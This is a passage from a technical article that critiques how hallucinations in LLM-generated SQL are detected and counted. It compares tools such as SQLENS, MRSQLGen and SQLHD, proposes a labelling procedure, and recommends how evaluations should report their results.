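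The index is part of a system called SAL, which gives the model the schema and tries to repair invalid references before running the query. SAL corrects predictable slips itself, such as `O.ORDERDATE` for `O.O_ORDERDATE`. It sends the model a list of any other invalid references, along with the valid columns, and asks it to try again. On the team's 500 Oracle questions, the automatic corrections fixed 22 queries and the retries fixed another 15.

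GPT-4o-mini answered 2.2% of the questions correctly without schema information and 62.6% with SAL. Nearly all of this gain seems to come from the schema information, since a fixed, handwritten description of the schema raised accuracy to 62.0%. Mishra and colleagues also told the model when its query had run but returned the wrong result. The model fixed none of these 174 queries.

### Counting differences from the reference

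The join-counting rule in *Tracing Recurrent and Emergent Hallucination Patterns in Decomposed Text-to-SQL Generation* catches the harmless join from `orders` to `customers`, because the reference for order amounts has no joins. But it can also flag a join that the query needs. Suppose the question is which customers have placed an order above 60, and the annotator wrote a nested query:

```sql
SELECT DISTINCT name
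FROM customers
WHERE id IN (SELECT customer_id FROM orders WHERE amount > 60);
```

The model writes a join instead:

```sql
SELECT DISTINCT customers.name
FROM customers
JOIN orders ON orders.customer_id = customers.id
WHERE orders.amount > 60;
```

Both queries return the name of every customer with at least one order above 60, so they are equivalent. The reference has no joins and the model's query has one, so the rule labels the model's join redundant. But removing that join would make the query invalid, because `orders.amount` would refer to a table the query no longer includes.

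The rule also ignores join conditions, so it does not flag `orders.order_id = customers.id` if the reference and the generated query each have one join. A better test for redundancy would delete the extra table and check whether the shorter query is equivalent, as in query minimization.

The study's other rules overlap with this one. An extra table also counts as "attribute overanalysis", and a kind of join that the reference lacks counts as "clause abuse". A single harmless join could therefore get three labels, so adding up the category counts would exaggerate how much unsupported content a model produces.

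Another rule flags filter values that differ from those in the reference. This catches `'FR'` and the coincidental match between `amount > 50` and `amount > 60` without running either query. But it would also flag `amount >= 61`, which is equivalent to `amount > 60` if all amounts are whole numbers. Most of the rules look for additions, so they are less likely to detect a filter that the model left out.

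### Combining signals from the database and a model

Gong and colleagues' tool, SQLENS, doesn't need a reference query. It has 14 checks, which the team calls signals. Nine of them use the database and five ask an LLM about the query. Three of the database signals are especially relevant to hallucinations and redundant joins:

- The join signal finds the tables whose columns the query uses outside its join conditions. It then works out the smallest set of tables that connects them through known keys (a "minimum Steiner tree"), and flags the query if it uses more tables than that.
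- The join-condition signal flags a condition that doesn't follow from the schema's keys. It accepts a foreign key matched with its primary key, or two foreign keys that refer to the same primary key.
- The empty-filter signal runs each filter separately and flags the query if no row meets one of them.

In the query with the harmless join, `amount` is the only column used outside the join condition. The smallest set of tables is therefore `orders` alone, and the join signal flags the query for using two. The join-condition signal would flag `orders.order_id = customers.id`, and the empty-filter signal would flag `country = 'FR'`.

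The join signal flagged 3% to 8% of passing BIRD queries for the three systems. The paper's appendix also covers four other sets of queries, including BIRD queries that Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote from a plain prompt. In the table, failing queries are those that ran but returned the wrong result.

| Queries | Passing queries flagged | Failing queries flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt, BIRD | 99 of 850 (12%) | 84 of 589 (14%) |
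| Plain prompt, Spider | 16 of 818 (2%) | 12 of 209 (6%) |
| DIN-SQL, Spider | 26 of 789 (3%) | 13 of 227 (6%) |
| MAC-SQL, Spider | 19 of 816 (2%) | 12 of 208 (6%) |

With the plain prompt on BIRD, the signal flagged passing queries almost as often as failing ones. This weakens the case for treating an extra table as a sign that the model is confused. The gap is larger on Spider, but each flagged share of failing queries there is based on only 12 or 13 flagged queries.

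Gong and colleagues label a query correct if its result matches the reference query's, so they count a flag on such a query as a false alarm. They attribute the signal's lower precision on MAC-SQL and CHESS to redundant joins that don't affect the result. An evaluator who wants to detect redundant joins would consider those flags correct, so the published figure understates the signal's precision for that purpose.

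Invented join conditions are much easier to detect from the result. Across the seven sets of queries, four from BIRD and three from Spider, the join-condition signal flagged 75 queries, of which 72 failed. The signal checks joins only against documented keys, so some of the three that passed may have used a valid connection that the schema doesn't declare.

#### How SQLENS weighs the signals

SQLENS combines its signals through weak supervision, which trains a classifier on unreliable labels when correct ones aren't available. Each signal labels a query "wrong" if it finds a problem and gives no label otherwise. To balance this, a query can get a "right" label in three ways: if no signal finds a problem, if no database signal does, or if no LLM signal does.

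A statistical model then estimates how reliable each voter is from the pattern of agreement. If $\Lambda$ stands for the votes and $Y$ for the unknown true label, it chooses the parameters $\theta$ that make the observed votes most likely:

$$\theta^* = \arg\min_\theta \left(-\log \sum_Y p_\theta(\Lambda, Y)\right)$$

The sum covers both possible labels, right and wrong, because the true label is unknown. Roughly, a signal gets more weight if it tends to agree with other signals. The model produces a probability that each query is right, and SQLENS trains its final classifier on those probabilities.

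If a harmless redundant join triggers only the join signal, the other signals' votes will tend to outweigh it. This is reasonable for predicting whether the result is right, but an evaluator who wants to know what the query contains should keep the separate signals as well as the combined score.

Gong and colleagues compared SQLENS with asking Claude 3.5 Sonnet to judge the queries it had written. They used the F1 score, which combines precision $P$ and recall $R$:

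$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P + R}$$

SQLENS's F1 averaged 25.78 percentage points higher than the better self-evaluation method's over the seven sets. On BIRD, the gain came mainly from finding more wrong queries. Among MAC-SQL's wrong queries, a yes-or-no self-evaluation found 8% and SQLENS found 45%, with similar precision (66% and 63%). FLEX's judge, GPT-4o, was also unreliable without a reference query. Newer models may be better at judging their own work.

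The team also had the model repair its BIRD queries, either after only reviewing them or with SQLENS's error reports. In the next table, "repaired" means that a query went from failing to passing, and "broken" means that it went from passing to failing.

| System | Repaired by self-review | Broken by self-review | Repaired with SQLENS | Broken with SQLENS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt | 22 | 21 | 66 | 16 |
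| DIN-SQL | 233 | 24 | 303 | 20 |
| MAC-SQL | 39 | 27 | 78 | 18 |
| CHESS | 23 | 11 | 40 | 12 |

SQLENS raised DIN-SQL's accuracy by 20.5 percentage points, but DIN-SQL started at only 39.5%. The other three systems gained between 1.8 and 4.0 points. Removing a harmless join from a query that already passes doesn't change these figures, because it counts as neither a repair nor a break.

### Rewording the question

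Metamorphic testing is a way to test a program when nobody knows the right output. *Bidirectional Empowerment of Metamorphic Testing and Large Language Models* (Zheng, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes it as checking a relation that must hold between the outputs for related inputs. For example, a program that computes sines should return the same value for $x$ and $\pi - x$. If the two values differ, the tester can tell that at least one is wrong without knowing the true sine. In text-to-SQL, the related inputs are usually different versions of a question.

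#### Orders in 2024

Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Validating LLM-Generated SQL Queries through Metamorphic Prompting*, give an example in which a user asks for the names of customers who placed orders in 2024. The database stores full dates, such as `'2024-05-03'`, but the model filters on `order_date = '2024'`, so the query returns nothing. The team's tool, MRSQLGen, has the model answer other versions of the question and compares the results on the same database:

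| New version | Required relation to the original result | New result | Does the relation hold? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orders in May 2024 | Subset | Bob, Charlie | No |
| Orders from 2023 to 2024 | Superset | Alice, Bob, Charlie, Diana | Yes |
| Orders in 2024, with instructions to work step by step | Equal | Alice, Bob, Charlie, Diana | No |

Anyone who placed an order in May 2024 also placed one in 2024, so Bob and Charlie should be in the original result. That result is empty, so the subset relation fails. The superset relation holds even though the original query is wrong, because the empty set is a subset of every set.

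A single violation could come from a mistake in the new query, so MRSQLGen looks at the share of relations that fail. Let $r$ be the original result and $r_i$ the result for the $i$th of $n$ new versions, with $\mathcal{R}_i$ the relation that should hold between them. The tool flags the original query if

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbb{1}[\neg \mathcal{R}_i(r, r_i)] > \rho n$$

The team found that a threshold $\rho$ of 80% worked best. In the table, two of the three relations (67%) fail, so these versions alone would not flag the query. MRSQLGen has 26 rules for creating versions, and it chooses among them by looking up the mistakes that models made on similar questions.

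For GPT-4o's queries, MRSQLGen's F1 was 0.65 on Spider and 0.69 on BIRD. GPT-5.1, judging the same queries without a reference or any results, scored 0.49 and 0.52. But GPT-5.1 may have been a weak baseline. On the Spider queries written by three open models, its recall was 100% and its precision was between 17% and 26%, which suggests that it flagged nearly every query.

Lowering the voting threshold so that a single violation was enough to flag a query raised recall on BIRD from 69% to 87% but reduced precision from 70% to 49%.

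#### Labels based on execution accuracy

Lin and colleagues label a query as a hallucination if it runs but fails the execution accuracy check. In the terms used here, that label marks a failure. It therefore covers ordinary errors and correct queries that fail because the reference is wrong, but not hallucinations that leave the result unchanged. If MRSQLGen flagged a passing query for such a hallucination, its measured precision would fall.

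MRSQLGen can't reliably flag these queries, because it compares only results. Suppose a query with a redundant join returns the correct amounts, 50, 70, 20 and 90. If the model then correctly answers a question about amounts above 60, it gets 70 and 90, a subset of the first result, just as it would if the first query had no join. A correct result satisfies every relation that holds between correct answers, whatever the query contains. MRSQLGen can therefore flag a harmless join or a coincidental match only if the model gets the new versions of the question wrong or if one of the relations is invalid.

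To check for coincidental matches, the team read 100 passing Spider queries that differed in text from the reference and judged 98 of them correct. Coincidental matches therefore probably distort the Spider labels only a little, although with a sample of this size, their true share among such queries could be as high as 7%. The check does not reveal harmless redundant joins, because a query that contains one is still correct.

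The team's hallucination categories have the same limitation because they come from 3,968 incorrect queries by GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek-Coder. The category for faulty joins covers the use of irrelevant tables, but only in queries that had already failed.

#### What SQLHD compares

Yang and colleagues' tool, SQLHD, applies metamorphic testing in two stages. In the first, the model lists the tables and columns that a question needs, and SQLHD uses eight relations to check how the list changes when the question or schema changes. In the second, the model writes the query, and SQLHD uses nine more relations to check its result.

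SQLHD's first stage doesn't depend on results, so it could catch a harmless redundant join. If the model lists `customers` for one wording of the question about order amounts but not for another, SQLHD flags the difference. It misses the join if the model lists the unneeded table every time.

One of the first-stage relations seems to be wrong, at least as written in the published algorithm. It requires the list to stay the same when a condition is removed from the question. But "Which customers are in France?" needs the `country` column and "Which customers are there?" doesn't, so SQLHD would flag a model that handled both correctly.

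SQLHD's F1 ranged from 69.36% to 82.76% across Spider and BIRD questions and several models, including DeepSeek-V3. These scores are hard to interpret because the paper doesn't explain how the team decided which outputs contained hallucinations. It mentions that people inspected the discrepancies SQLHD found. If the labels came only from those inspections, they would omit any hallucinations SQLHD missed, and its recall of 82% to 98% would be too high.

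The paper is also inconsistent about what it counts as a positive. In its formulas, the positive class is "no hallucination", but in its discussion, high recall means that SQLHD rarely misses a hallucination. If the scores were calculated with those formulas, a tool that never flagged anything would have a recall of 100%, and the F1 scores would be poor evidence that SQLHD detects hallucinations.

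### Four cases on the shop database

The table applies each check to an invented column (`c.nation`), an invented filter value (`'FR'`), a coincidental match (`amount > 50` for "above 60") and the harmless join from `orders` to `customers`. Its entries are for a reference query that is correct and has no unneeded joins. The reference rules flag all four cases but also flag some valid queries. A bounded equivalence checker is more reliable for coincidental matches.

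| Check | Invented column | Invented filter value | Coincidental match | Harmless redundant join |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Execution accuracy | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Hallucination Index | Yes | No | No | No |
| Reference rules | Yes | Yes | Yes, because the values differ | Yes |
| SQLENS's separate signals | The database rejects the query first | Yes | Only if an LLM signal catches it | Yes |
| SQLHD | If the model doesn't repeat it for other versions | If the model doesn't repeat it for other versions | Not if the model answers the other versions correctly | Only if the list of tables changes between versions |
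| MRSQLGen | The database rejects the query first | If the model uses `'France'` for most other versions | Not if the model answers the other versions correctly | Not if the model answers the other versions correctly |

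## What an evaluation should count and report

Researchers have no agreed standard for labelling hallucinations in generated SQL, so evaluators have to choose a procedure and publish it with their results. The procedure proposed below records a query's result and its content separately, because either can be wrong while the other is right.

### A labelling procedure

1. Run the query. Record whether it crashes, returns a different result from the reference query or matches it, and under which comparison rule.
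2. Check the reference query and the question, for passing queries as well as failing ones.
3. List the query's tables, join conditions, filters, values, output columns, headings and comments. For each, write down what supports it, such as a word in the question, a key in the schema or a stored value.
4. For each part that has no support or serves no purpose, ask whether removing or correcting it could change the result on any database the schema allows.
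5. Look for anything the question asks for that the query lacks. An omission is an error, and a list of what the query contains won't reveal it.

An easy first check on a reference query is to run it by itself. *Certified Against Which Oracle?* (Liu, Qiao and colleagues, 2026) describes a question from a version of Spider that asks for the phone number of a student called Timmothy Ward. The reference filters on the name in lower case and returns nothing, while the model's query returns the number. Another reference ranks cars by fuel economy, but the database stores those figures as text, so the reference returns the wrong car.

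To see how the later steps work, suppose the shop's manager asks for the total of all orders above 60, and a model generates this:

```sql
SELECT SUM(orders.amount) AS total_eur
FROM orders
JOIN customers ON orders.customer_id = customers.id
WHERE orders.amount > 60 AND customers.country <> 'Spain';
```

The query returns 160, which is correct, so it passes.

| Part | Support | Could removing it change the result? | Label |
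|---|---|---|---|
| `SUM(orders.amount)` | "total of all orders" | Yes | Supported |
| `orders.amount > 60` | "above 60" | Yes | Supported |
| `customers.country <> 'Spain'` | None | Yes, if a customer in Spain places an order above 60 | Hallucination |
| Join to `customers` | A declared key, but the question doesn't need the table | No, once the country filter has gone | Redundancy |
| Heading `total_eur` | None | No, the total stays the same | Hallucination |

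The order of removal matters because the query needs the join as long as it filters on the country. An evaluator who tries to delete the join first will wrongly conclude that it is necessary.

Company conventions can also count as support. Arif and Singh's tool for monitoring queries in live use has a separate class for queries that apply every requested filter and add others. It accepts an extra filter, such as `is_deleted = 0`, if the company has listed it as a default. An evaluator should write such a list before reading any queries, because almost any filter would be easy to excuse afterwards. The tool works without a schema and treats every table and column name as valid, so it can't replace a check for invented names.

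### One hundred queries and five hallucination rates

The numbers in this tally are invented to show how much the definition matters.

| Result | Content | Queries |
|---|---|---|
| Pass | Clean | 60 |
| Pass | Harmless redundant join | 6 |
| Pass | Invented filter value that doesn't affect the test data | 4 |
| Fail | Names something that doesn't exist | 8 |
| Fail | Uses something real that nothing supports, such as an invented join condition | 7 |
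| Fail | Grounded mistake, such as a wrong boundary | 9 |
| Fail | Bad reference query or ambiguous question | 6 |

Execution accuracy is 70%. The hallucination rate could be any of these:

| What counts as a hallucination | Calculation | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Only names that don't exist | 8 | 8% |
| Unsupported content in failing queries | 8 + 7 | 15% |
| Unsupported content in any query | 8 + 7 + 4 | 19% |
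| Unsupported content and harmless redundant joins | 8 + 7 + 4 + 6 | 25% |
| Every failure | 8 + 7 + 9 + 6 | 30% |

Only 15 queries count toward both of the last two rates, although the rates are similar. The 25% also includes ten queries that passed, and the 30% also includes nine ordinary mistakes and six queries that may be correct.

The tally also shows that execution accuracy can be roughly right by luck. Four passing queries give wrong results on other data, and up to six failing queries are correct, so the true accuracy is between 66% and 72%.

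Real results can vary even more depending on the definition. In Mishra and colleagues' paper, 13 of the 500 queries didn't run, and four of those had valid names, so the paper's narrow definition covers at most nine queries (1.8%). Its broader definition covers all 187 failures (37.4%).

### Choosing a rule by purpose

Counting every failure adds nothing to a ranking of models, because it only reverses the order given by execution accuracy. Counting invented names is the easiest rule to reproduce, since a program can do it with only the query and the schema. However, strong models that can see the schema may never invent a name, and the count can't rank models that all score zero. *GROUND* (Pillai, 2026) found no invented tables or columns when Claude Opus 4.8 answered 100 business questions from the schema alone.

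Counting harmless joins can change which model ranks higher. Suppose a second model has unsupported content in 22% of its queries but never adds an unneeded table. The model in the tally does better if only unsupported content counts (19% against 22%) and worse if harmless joins count too (25% against 22%). Counting only unsupported content is fairer, because the harmless joins don't give users any more wrong answers, but it requires someone to read the passing queries and make some debatable judgments. Under any rule, the references need correcting first, since Jin and colleagues found that corrections reorder the leaderboard.

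Training is a better reason to count harmless joins. When the reward depends only on the result, all 70 passing queries get the full reward, including the four with invented filter values. Nair and colleagues also point out that a query with one wrong value gets the same zero as one that is hallucinated throughout, so the model can't learn which parts it got right. A separate reward for content could help with both problems. But a penalty for extra tables might teach a model to leave out tables it needs, so the penalty should be small and apply only when a check has shown that the join can't change the result. Coincidental matches are probably the more urgent problem, because an equivalence checker refuted about a third of the positive rewards in Zhu, Choi and colleagues' training runs.

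Someone who deploys a query tool for other people should worry most about wrong answers that look right. The narrowest rule counts only the eight queries with invented names, which produce an error message, so nobody will act on their results. It leaves out the other 22 failing queries, which return an answer. *Bounded Semantic Planning and Deterministic Compilation for Reliable Enterprise Text-to-SQL* (2026) reports three separate figures that suit this purpose: questions answered correctly, questions refused, and wrong queries that ran.

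A single score can combine these outcomes if the deployer decides how bad a wrong answer is. *Trajectory-Derived Confidence for Reliable, Resource-Aware Clinical Text-to-SQL Agents* (2026) uses the Reliability Score from an earlier benchmark, TrustSQL:

| Outcome | Score |
|---|---|
| Correct answer | $+1$ |
| Refusal of a question that has no answer in the database | $+1$ |
| Refusal of a question that has an answer | $0$ |
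| Wrong answer, or any answer to an unanswerable question | $-\lambda$ |

Suppose all 100 questions in the tally are answerable and the tool treats a crash as a refusal. Its total is $70 - 22\lambda$, which is 48 if $\lambda = 1$ and $-150$ if $\lambda = 10$. In the second case, a tool that refused every question would do better. If the tool has a probability $p$ of answering an answerable question correctly, it should answer only when

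$$p - \lambda(1 - p) > 0, \quad \text{or} \quad p > \frac{\lambda}{1 + \lambda}$$

For $\lambda = 10$, this means being at least 91% sure. The four coincidental matches still get full marks. That may be acceptable for a query that someone runs once, but a company that saves queries and reruns them every month also needs to count unsupported content.

A single rate is of little use to a developer looking for causes. The eight invented names need a schema check, the nine grounded mistakes need work on the model's logic, and the six disputed cases need a better benchmark. Reading only the failures, which gives the 15% figure, saves time but misses the four queries, out of 19 with unsupported content, that no test has caught.

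### Harmless joins on a separate line

An evaluator can report "19% unsupported content, plus 6% harmless redundancy" and let readers add the two if they prefer the broader definition. This works better than choosing one definition, because it separates content that has no basis from content that has a basis but no use.

The heading `total_eur` counts as a hallucination and a harmless join along a declared key does not, although neither can change the total. This is consistent because the heading contains a claim about the currency that a reader may act on, while the join contains no such claim.

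A more practical objection is that people tend to quote only the first number, which would give developers little reason to reduce redundancy, even if it often accompanies more serious confusion. This is a fair concern, and the best response is probably to show both numbers wherever either appears. Merging them would be worse, because a model could then lower its hallucination rate just by writing tidier SQL, as it could if unrequested columns counted as hallucinations.

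### Queries, elements and denominators

So far, each query has counted once, however many unsupported elements it has. Counting the elements themselves, such as tables, conditions and values, gives a very different figure. If the 100 queries contain 1,000 elements and 30 of those have no support, the element rate is 3%. A model can lower this rate by writing longer queries with more supported elements, even if it invents just as much. The query rate is easier to interpret for someone who wants to know how often to expect a problem, while the element rate is a better measure of how much needs repair.

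Counting by category gives a total between the number of queries with hallucinations and the number of individual hallucinations. *Tracing Recurrent and Emergent Hallucination Patterns in Decomposed Text-to-SQL Generation* counts each type of hallucination at most once per query, so three invented columns count as one, but an invented column and a wrong filter value count as two.

An evaluation should also state the denominator of each rate it reports. In the tally, 4 of the 70 passing queries (5.7%) contain unsupported content, a figure users can use to judge how far to trust a query that has passed. Of the 19 queries with unsupported content, 4 (21%) pass, which testers can use to judge how much the result check misses. Calling either figure "the rate of hidden hallucinations" will confuse readers.

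An evaluator who reads a random 20 of the 70 passing queries has a 25% chance of missing all four.

Reviewing only the failures also biases the accuracy figure upward, because it can turn failures into passes but not the reverse. For example, Liu, Qiao and colleagues tested systems that answer only when their confidence is high enough, with a threshold meant to keep wrong answers to 10% of all questions. The table shows the share of questions that one model, Kwai-AutoSQL-32B, answered wrongly according to different judges.

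| How the answers were judged | Wrong answers |
|---|---|
| Results on one database | 10% |
| Results on many databases | 20% |
| Results on many databases, after an AI reviewer excused some of the failures | 5% |
| Two SQL experts, reading passing and failing answers | 17% |

The second and third figures come from the same stricter test, but the reviewer looked only at answers that failed it. The experts found that 15% of this model's passing answers were also wrong.

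### Agreement between annotators

Two people can agree well on whether a query answers its question. Liu and colleagues' experts judged 1,028 answers without seeing the reference queries, and agreed on whether an answer was right in 97.9% of cases ($\kappa = 0.94$). Annotators would probably agree less often on whether a wrong filter is a hallucination or an error, since that depends on what each annotator accepts as support.

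More detailed labels tend to be less reliable. The AI judge in Dasu and colleagues' study agreed with human labels on 94% of outcomes, but on only 67% of labels for how a model hallucinated, such as confidently or with a warning. Evaluators should therefore report agreement separately for each set of labels.

Agreement between two runs of the same AI reviewer is weak evidence that the labels are correct. Liu and colleagues had one model explain, in two independent passes, why answers failed the stricter test. The passes chose the same one of five explanations in 85% of cases. But when human experts examined 113 of the questions, they agreed with the AI about whether the reference was faulty on only 64% of them. The experts agreed more often with the AI's stronger verdicts. They confirmed 91% of the suspected faults that both passes reported without hedging, but only 10% of those that needed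 a third pass to settle.

Human annotators can disagree for good reasons too. In *Evaluating Cross-Domain Text-to-SQL Models and Benchmarks* (2023), two annotators judged generated queries and reference queries together, treating the references as if a model had written them. When they disagreed, each read the other's explanation and reconsidered, but four cases remained in dispute. Reporting such cases as unresolved is more honest than forcing a label on them, particularly when the question is ambiguous.

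### Two studies that report hallucination and accuracy

*Semantic Layers for Reliable LLM-Powered Data Analytics* (2026) tests whether models do better when they can read a short document explaining a company's terms and calculations. Each model answered the same 99 retail questions with and without the document.

| Model | Accuracy without the document | Accuracy with it | Answers fixed | Answers broken |
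|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 50.5% | 67.7% | 22 | 5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 46.5% | 68.7% | 30 | 8 |
| GPT-5.4 | 45.5% | 68.7% | 27 | 4 |

The paper defines hallucination as a confidently expressed answer that is wrong. In the invented tally, this would give a rate of 22%, because the eight queries that crash give no answer. The paper's title and conclusion mention hallucination, but it doesn't report a separate rate. Its accuracy figures only set an upper limit of about 50% to 55% without the document and 31% to 32% with it, since some failures may have been crashes. Pillai nevertheless says the study scored "a single paired hallucination rate".

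Many of the failures the paper describes would not be hallucinations under the definition used here. In one, the models added up daily stock counts and got totals about a thousand times too high. In another, they took "last quarter" to mean the quarter before today, although the data end in 2009. The tables and columns are real and the queries address the question, so these failures are either errors or the result of an ambiguous question. The improvement in accuracy is still large. Both authors work at Cube, which sells this kind of software, and the judge was Claude Sonnet 4.6, one of the tested models. But the same judge graded both conditions, so any bias should affect the gain less than the scores.

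Pillai does publish hallucination rates, with a separate flag for each of six types. When Claude Opus 4.8 answered the 100 business questions from the schema alone, the rates were:

| Type | Share of questions |
|---|---|
| Invented table or column | 0% |
| Invented or altered business formula | 1% |
| Unapproved join | 12% |
| Counting at the wrong level | 15% |
| Missing a required filter | 78% |
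| Ignoring the user's access limits | 78% |
| Any of the six | 79% |

Separate flags are very useful here because the 79% total is misleading. Nearly all of it comes from omitting company rules that the model had never received, such as counting only closed repair orders or showing managers only their own region. These omissions could cause serious harm in a real company, but they aren't hallucinations in the sense used here.

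Pillai repeated the test on 40 questions about real vehicle safety complaints. The model returned the right values for 65% of the questions that needed a query (22 of 34), and 78% of all the questions had a flag (31 of 40). Only nine questions had no flag, so at least 13 of the 22 right results must have come from flagged queries. Readers have to work this out because the paper did not report flags separately for right and wrong results.

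Pillai's own system, GROUND, had no flags in either test. This result is less impressive because GROUND runs the same checks on each query and prompts the model to try again if one fails. The checks raised no false alarms on the reference queries, but Pillai acknowledges that they could miss violations and that an independent evaluator should test the system.

### What to publish

A useful report would include:

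- execution accuracy, with the comparison rule and the number of test databases
- a count of supported and unsupported content among passing queries and among failing ones, with redundancy on its own line
- the number of bad references and ambiguous questions, and whether the evaluator also looked for them among passing queries
- the definition of hallucination, with examples of borderline cases and a list of accepted default filters
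- the agreement between annotators for each set of labels
- the questions, generated queries, references and labels, so that others can apply a different definition

If a program assigns the labels, readers also need to know how often it is wrong. *Business Truth, not SQL Accuracy* (2026) measures how often its checker flags a reference query and how often it passes a bad answer. Both rates are needed because a checker that never flags anything would score perfectly on the first.

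Results from small samples need error margins. If 19 of 100 queries contain hallucinations, the 95% confidence interval for the hallucination rate runs from about 13% to 28%. For 4 of the 70 passing queries, it runs from 2% to 14%. When several models answer the same requests, their answers are not independent, because a misleading request can cause errors in all of them. Dasu and colleagues allow for this by resampling whole requests instead of single responses. In their data, the choice of request explained 34% of the variation in outcomes and the choice of model explained 15%, so adding requests would probably make a hallucination rate more reliable than adding models would.
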